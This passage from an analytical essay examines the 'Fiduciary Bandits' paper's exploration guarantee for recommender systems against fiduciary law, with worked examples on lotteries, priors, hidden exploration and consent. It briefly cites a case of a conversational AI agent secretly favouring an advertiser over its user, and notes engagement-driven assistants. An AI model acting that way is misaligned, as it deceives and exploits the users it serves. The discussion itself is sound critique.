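Pr(Xⱼ > 0) · E[M | Xⱼ > 0] / |μⱼ|,

where M is the highest reward among all the untried arms. The system recalculates the index after each trial.

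In a small example, each of three arms has two equally likely rewards. One arm yields 3 or −1, with a mean of 1. Arm A yields 1 or −3, with a mean of −1, and arm B yields 10 or −13, with a mean of −1.5. If the positive-mean arm yields 3, the system can go on to try every arm, so the order matters only if that arm yields −1. In that case, the long-run expected reward is about 1.88 if the system starts with arm A, as sorting by mean would suggest, and 2.05 if it starts with arm B. The index is 3.0 for arm A and 3.3 for arm B, so it correctly ranks B first.

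No later paper on Ben-Porat's publication list, which runs into 2026, addresses the conjecture, but changing this example shows that it is false as printed. Suppose the positive arm's reward is either 1,000 or −998. Its mean is still 1, and the system still finds everything if the reward is 1,000, so starting with arm B is still better by the same amount. But M now includes the possible 1,000, which raises the index to about 251 for arm A and only 168 for arm B, so the rule puts arm A first. The researchers' supporting proof, for the case of a single positive arm, compares only the rewards of the untried negative arms. If M is restricted in the same way, arm B again has the higher index in this example.

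## Does the guarantee amount to acting in the user's interest?

Bahar and colleagues do not claim that EAIR fulfils a fiduciary duty, which they describe as a requirement, borrowed from law, to use everything one knows in the client's interest. Only a delegate meets that requirement. They do expect that authorities might impose EAIR as a fairness constraint in some fields. A regulator considering this would need to know how much of a fiduciary duty EAIR covers.

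### What a fiduciary owes in law

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain that fiduciary duties apply when one party has power over another's affairs and no contract could specify everything that party should do. In the United States, the two main duties are loyalty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own, and care, which means meeting the standards of good professional practice. Courts have derived narrower duties from these for each profession. Lawyers must avoid conflicts of interest, doctors must obtain informed consent, and trustees must invest prudently.

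Legal scholars disagree about whether online platforms should have similar duties. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 to make digital companies "information fiduciaries" that owe their users loyalty, confidentiality and care, as Tuch recounts in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the harms caused by dominant platforms do call for legal intervention, but they doubted that this concept was the right one and argued that it could solve only a small fraction of the problems. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes a more specific rule that would prohibit companies from designing digital tools that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

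Recent proposals extend the idea to AI assistants, although *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not yet apply to conversational AI. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that an assistant's developer owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour because the developer controls matters central to their welfare, and users cannot check its decisions and come to rely on it over time. The developer has also, in effect, undertaken to act for users by designing a product that appears to do so. Lange holds that a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone.

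This argument applies only loosely to the users in *Fiduciary Bandits*, who each arrive once, take one arm and leave. It applies more closely to the apps the model represents, because many drivers use the same navigation app every day.

### The default arm is a low benchmark

EAIR only requires the system to match the default arm, even when it has found something better. In the last lottery of the four-arm example, the system could give the next user a certain reward of 7 from arm 3. Instead, it offers an equal chance of arm 3 and the untried arm 4, which has an expected reward of 5. The user's expected reward is therefore only 6, the same as the default arm's.

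The paper doesn't take the calculation further, but the gap grows as the system finds better arms. If the best arm so far had yielded a reward of 9, FEE would recommend arm 4 with probability 0.75, and the lottery's expected reward would still be only 6. FEE explores as much as the guarantee permits, so a user who receives one of these lotteries gets none of the expected benefit of the better arm.

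The lottery also doesn't reduce the total expected loss. It only divides that loss among more people before the draw. When the best known arm has a reward of 7, it takes two users on average for one to try arm 4. Each loses 1 in expectation, for a total of 2. A single user sent directly to arm 4 would also lose 2 in expectation.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that the user has a legitimate complaint. It applies agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents, and it counts it as a harm when disloyalty keeps a user from receiving the full benefit of an agent's actions. By that test, an offer worth 6 is inadequate when the agent could have provided 7.

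The best reply comes from the law of trusts, where a trustee often has several beneficiaries with conflicting interests and cannot do the best possible thing for each. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality for such cases. The trustee may treat beneficiaries unequally but must not let self-interest or favouritism affect the balance between them. A recommender that serves a million users could be in the same position. It chooses explorers by lottery, gains nothing from the result and uses what it learns to help the other users.

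But this reply would also justify full exploration, which is impartial too if the system picks the first users at random. Impartiality alone therefore gives no reason to impose EAIR's minimum. The reply also conflicts with Bahar and colleagues' definition of an individual guarantee as something the system owes each user regardless of the others. Lange likewise analyzes the relationship between the developer and each individual user, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. The disagreement is therefore about whether users are joint beneficiaries of one trust or separate clients, like a doctor's patients.

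A more practical reply is that real users come back. A driver who accepts a lottery worth 6 today may benefit tomorrow from what other drivers discovered, and may be better off overall. Chakarov and colleagues suggest further research on users who stay for a long time and so might value information for its future use. Neither they nor Bahar and colleagues model such users, so it remains unknown how far later gains would compensate them.

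### The promise covers a lottery, but the user gets one arm

In the last lottery, half the users get arm 4, with an expected reward of 5, although the system has a record showing that the default arm gives a reward of 6.

Bahar and colleagues can reply that this differs from the betrayal of trust they criticise in older mechanisms. An EAIR lottery is worth at least as much as the default arm even to someone with the full record, because nobody knows the result of the draw in advance.

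But the system has the result of the draw before it makes the recommendation. Once it has drawn arm 4, it can determine that it is about to recommend an arm worth 5 to someone who could have 6. The paper objects to incentive compatibility on the grounds that an adviser should answer for what it knew when it gave the advice. Applied after the draw, the same principle rules out EAIR lotteries that include a weaker arm and leaves EPIR as the loosest acceptable standard. The paper does not extend its argument this way, although it does offer EPIR as a stricter alternative.

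Calling the lottery a "portfolio" makes it sound more like ordinary fiduciary practice than it is. Benthall and Shekman explain that the prudent investor rule ties a trustee's duties to modern portfolio theory, under which a risky share can be a sensible part of a balanced fund. The beneficiary owns the whole fund, so gains on one share can offset losses on another, but a user who draws arm 4 gets nothing from arm 3 to offset a poor result.

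Expected reward also ignores risk. A certain 6 and an even chance of 0 or 12 count as equal, though many people would prefer the certain 6. In their 2025 follow-up, Bahar and colleagues suggest replacing each reward X with f(X), where f represents how much the user values that reward. If a user values each reward at its square root, for example, an extra unit matters more when the reward is low.

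This change would make the system more cautious. In the four-arm example, the highest permitted probability for arm 4 falls from 90 percent to about 74 percent in the first lottery, and from 50 percent to about 33 percent in the last. The faster planning method still works if f preserves the ranking of the weak arms, as any function that increases with reward does. The proposal therefore deals well with risk, provided that the designer knows how users feel about risk and that they all feel much the same. It doesn't help someone who objects to ever being recommended the weaker arm.

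### The guarantee is only as good as the prior

The paper assumes that the system's prior for each arm is correct. Suppose the prior gives arms like arm 4 an average reward of 5, but their true average is 3. The last lottery then has an expected reward of 5, which is below the minimum of 6, although by the system's calculations it meets the minimum. The system can't detect the error in time, because an arm's prior matters only until that arm is first tried, and the rewards of other arms provide no information about it.

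Human fiduciaries also rely on uncertain judgements. The duty of care requires them to follow sound professional practice, and an honest forecast can be wrong without breaching that duty. This is a reasonable defence of EAIR, but it requires a separate standard for how carefully the designer chose the prior.

A designer can also allow for error. If arm 4's mean could be anywhere from 3 to 5, the system can use 3 in its calculations and recommend arm 4 with a probability of at most 25 percent. The lottery is then worth at least 6 throughout that range. This modification, which the paper doesn't include, would protect users but slow exploration or prevent some of it.

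Incentive compatibility also requires the designer to know what users know. Chakarov and colleagues point out that a driver who hears a traffic report on the radio may ignore an exploratory suggestion. In their two-arm example, where half of users privately see the full history, the system can still learn if it stops requiring everyone to comply. It keeps making exploratory recommendations until someone who hasn't seen the history follows one, which takes a limited number of attempts on average. But if every user sees the history, no message can persuade anyone to explore.

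Under the successful method, informed users refuse to explore, so only uninformed users bear the losses from exploring. Chakarov and colleagues do not discuss this troubling consequence. Their example has no individual guarantee, but adding EAIR would not remove the problem. In the four-arm example, an informed user who was recommended arm 4 would take arm 3 instead and get 7, while an uninformed user would still face a lottery worth 6. Protecting the people least able to check the advice they receive is one of the main reasons for fiduciary law, yet those people would do all the exploring.

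Chakarov and colleagues also consider users who know only that the true prior is one of several possibilities. They assume that a user may choose any arm unless another is at least as good under every possible prior and strictly better under at least one. This can give users so much freedom that the system never learns about some arms. In one example with two possible priors, arm 1 gives a reward of 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second, while arm 2 does the reverse. Arm 3 gives 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability under both. The assumption always allows users to choose arm 3, whatever information the system provides, so arms 1 and 2 may remain untried even when arm 3 gives only 0.25.

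*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes the need to know users' priors by using a measure called swap regret. An algorithm has no swap regret if replacing every recommendation of one arm with another arm would not have raised the total reward, whichever two arms are chosen. A user who thinks she is equally likely to be in any round therefore does best by following the recommendation. This works even if users have conflicting beliefs and rewards change over time.

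Real algorithms have a small regret, so following them is only approximately the best choice. Users must also believe that every arm has a reasonable chance of being the best and that average rewards change slowly. Above all, they must be at least somewhat unsure of their place in line. Ramalingam and colleagues note that earlier mechanisms work even for someone certain of being customer number 113,495, while theirs requires customers to be unsure of their position by roughly 500 places either way.

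Their result largely removes the need for a shared prior when the aim is to persuade users to comply. It does not provide EAIR's protection, because regret is a total over many rounds. An algorithm can have low regret and still give a few users much less reward than the default arm would have.

### The model has no conflict of interest

Loyalty rules exist mainly because advisers may profit at their clients' expense. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* gives the example of a conversational agent that secretly favours an advertiser over the user. A fiduciary agent would have to disclose the conflict, remove it or refuse to provide the service. The system in *Fiduciary Bandits* has no such conflict of interest, so the paper is about fairness between clients and assumes the adviser's loyalty.

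Khan and Pozen's criticism shows that this assumption leaves out the interests of a platform's owners. In a 2020 version of his defence for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Tuch reports that critics consider Balkin's proposal incompatible with Delaware corporate law and with companies' powerful self-interests. If owners profit from keeping users online or steering them towards advertisers, they have more reason to build an algorithm that does so than one designed to maximise users' welfare.

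EAIR's minimum applies whatever the system's goal is, which would limit the harm a self-interested platform could do, but it would still permit serious disloyalty. Suppose exploration of the four arms has shown that arm 3 gives a reward of 7 and arm 4 a reward of 2, but the platform earns a commission on arm 4. EAIR would let the platform send a fifth of users to arm 4 forever and the rest to arm 3, because each user's expected reward would be exactly 6, the same as from the default arm. EPIR would forbid this, but it would still let the platform promote the default arm over arm 3. Only the delegate standard would require arm 3. This example, which is not in the paper, shows that EAIR is a plausible compromise only when the system has no reason to recommend a bad arm except to learn about it.

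The model also assumes that the reward accurately measures the user's interest. Lange warns that commercial assistants can face a conflict of loyalty when engagement, retention or satisfaction metrics influence how developers optimise them. He cites research showing that maximising engagement can give a system an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. If a platform measured reward in clicks, EAIR would guarantee only that users would click at least as much, in expectation, as they would on the default arm. The designer would be at fault, since the mathematics doesn't require such a poor measure, but the guarantee would hold whether or not clicks reflected users' interests.

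Differences in taste cause a similar problem. If arm 3 is worth 12 to half of users and 2 to the other half, its average of 7 is better than a default of 6, but the second half would lose 4 by taking it. The natural solution is to apply the guarantee separately to groups with similar tastes. Each group would then have to do more of its own exploring, because a trial by someone with different tastes would reveal less.

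### Hidden exploration and informed consent

IC-FEE gets users to explore by making exploratory recommendations look like ordinary ones. That seems inconsistent with candour and with the informed consent that doctors must obtain. Bahar and colleagues call the technique "hidden exploration" in their follow-up, but they do not make the comparison with consent.

Medical trials show that some secrecy is compatible with consent. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials*, study how to make people willing to join a trial that assigns treatments at random. Researchers must fix the design in advance and explain it to patients. As far as possible, they hide interim results and each patient's treatment, because knowing these could bias the trial. In the proposed design, patients in the main trial are somewhat more likely to receive the treatment that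 looked better in an initial group. The aim is for each patient to expect a better result from joining than from staying out.

IC-FEE could work in much the same way. Its proof assumes that users know the rule, so a platform could publish the rule without weakening their incentive to comply. With the priors in the four-arm example, it could announce that one person in each block of about 8,300 will test an option and that nobody will know who it is. Users would have more control than trial patients in one respect, because they see which arm the system recommends and can refuse it. They would also have EAIR's minimum, which the system calculates from the full record, whereas Li and Slivkins require only that joining looks worthwhile given what the patient believes.

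Patients, by contrast, agree to take part. Li and Slivkins note that platforms typically do not tell users about experiments and that asking them to opt in is uncommon, though it may be necessary when the stakes are high. A platform using IC-FEE could still ask, and under EAIR users have a reason to agree, because joining never lowers their expected reward below the default arm's. Some might still prefer a delegate that used other people's discoveries without asking them to explore. If too many chose such a delegate, few users would be left to explore.

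Paying users to explore would remove the need to hide anything from them. When arm 3 gives a reward of 7 and arm 4 has an expected reward of 5, the system could tell a user that arm 4 is a test and offer compensation worth 2, so that the user expects as much as from the best known arm. In the paper's model, each arm needs only one trial and the compensation for it is at most H, so the total is at most KH however many users there are. With ten arms and rewards of up to 50, the limit is 500 units of reward.

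Bahar and colleagues do not consider paying users to explore, nor does most of the research they build on. Li and Slivkins caution that subsidies may be too expensive when an experiment needs many participants, as it would if rewards varied from one trial to the next, and that subsidies may attract mainly poorer or more adventurous people. A platform that paid users to explore could tell each of them the truth, but it might still leave most of the exploring to those who most needed the money.
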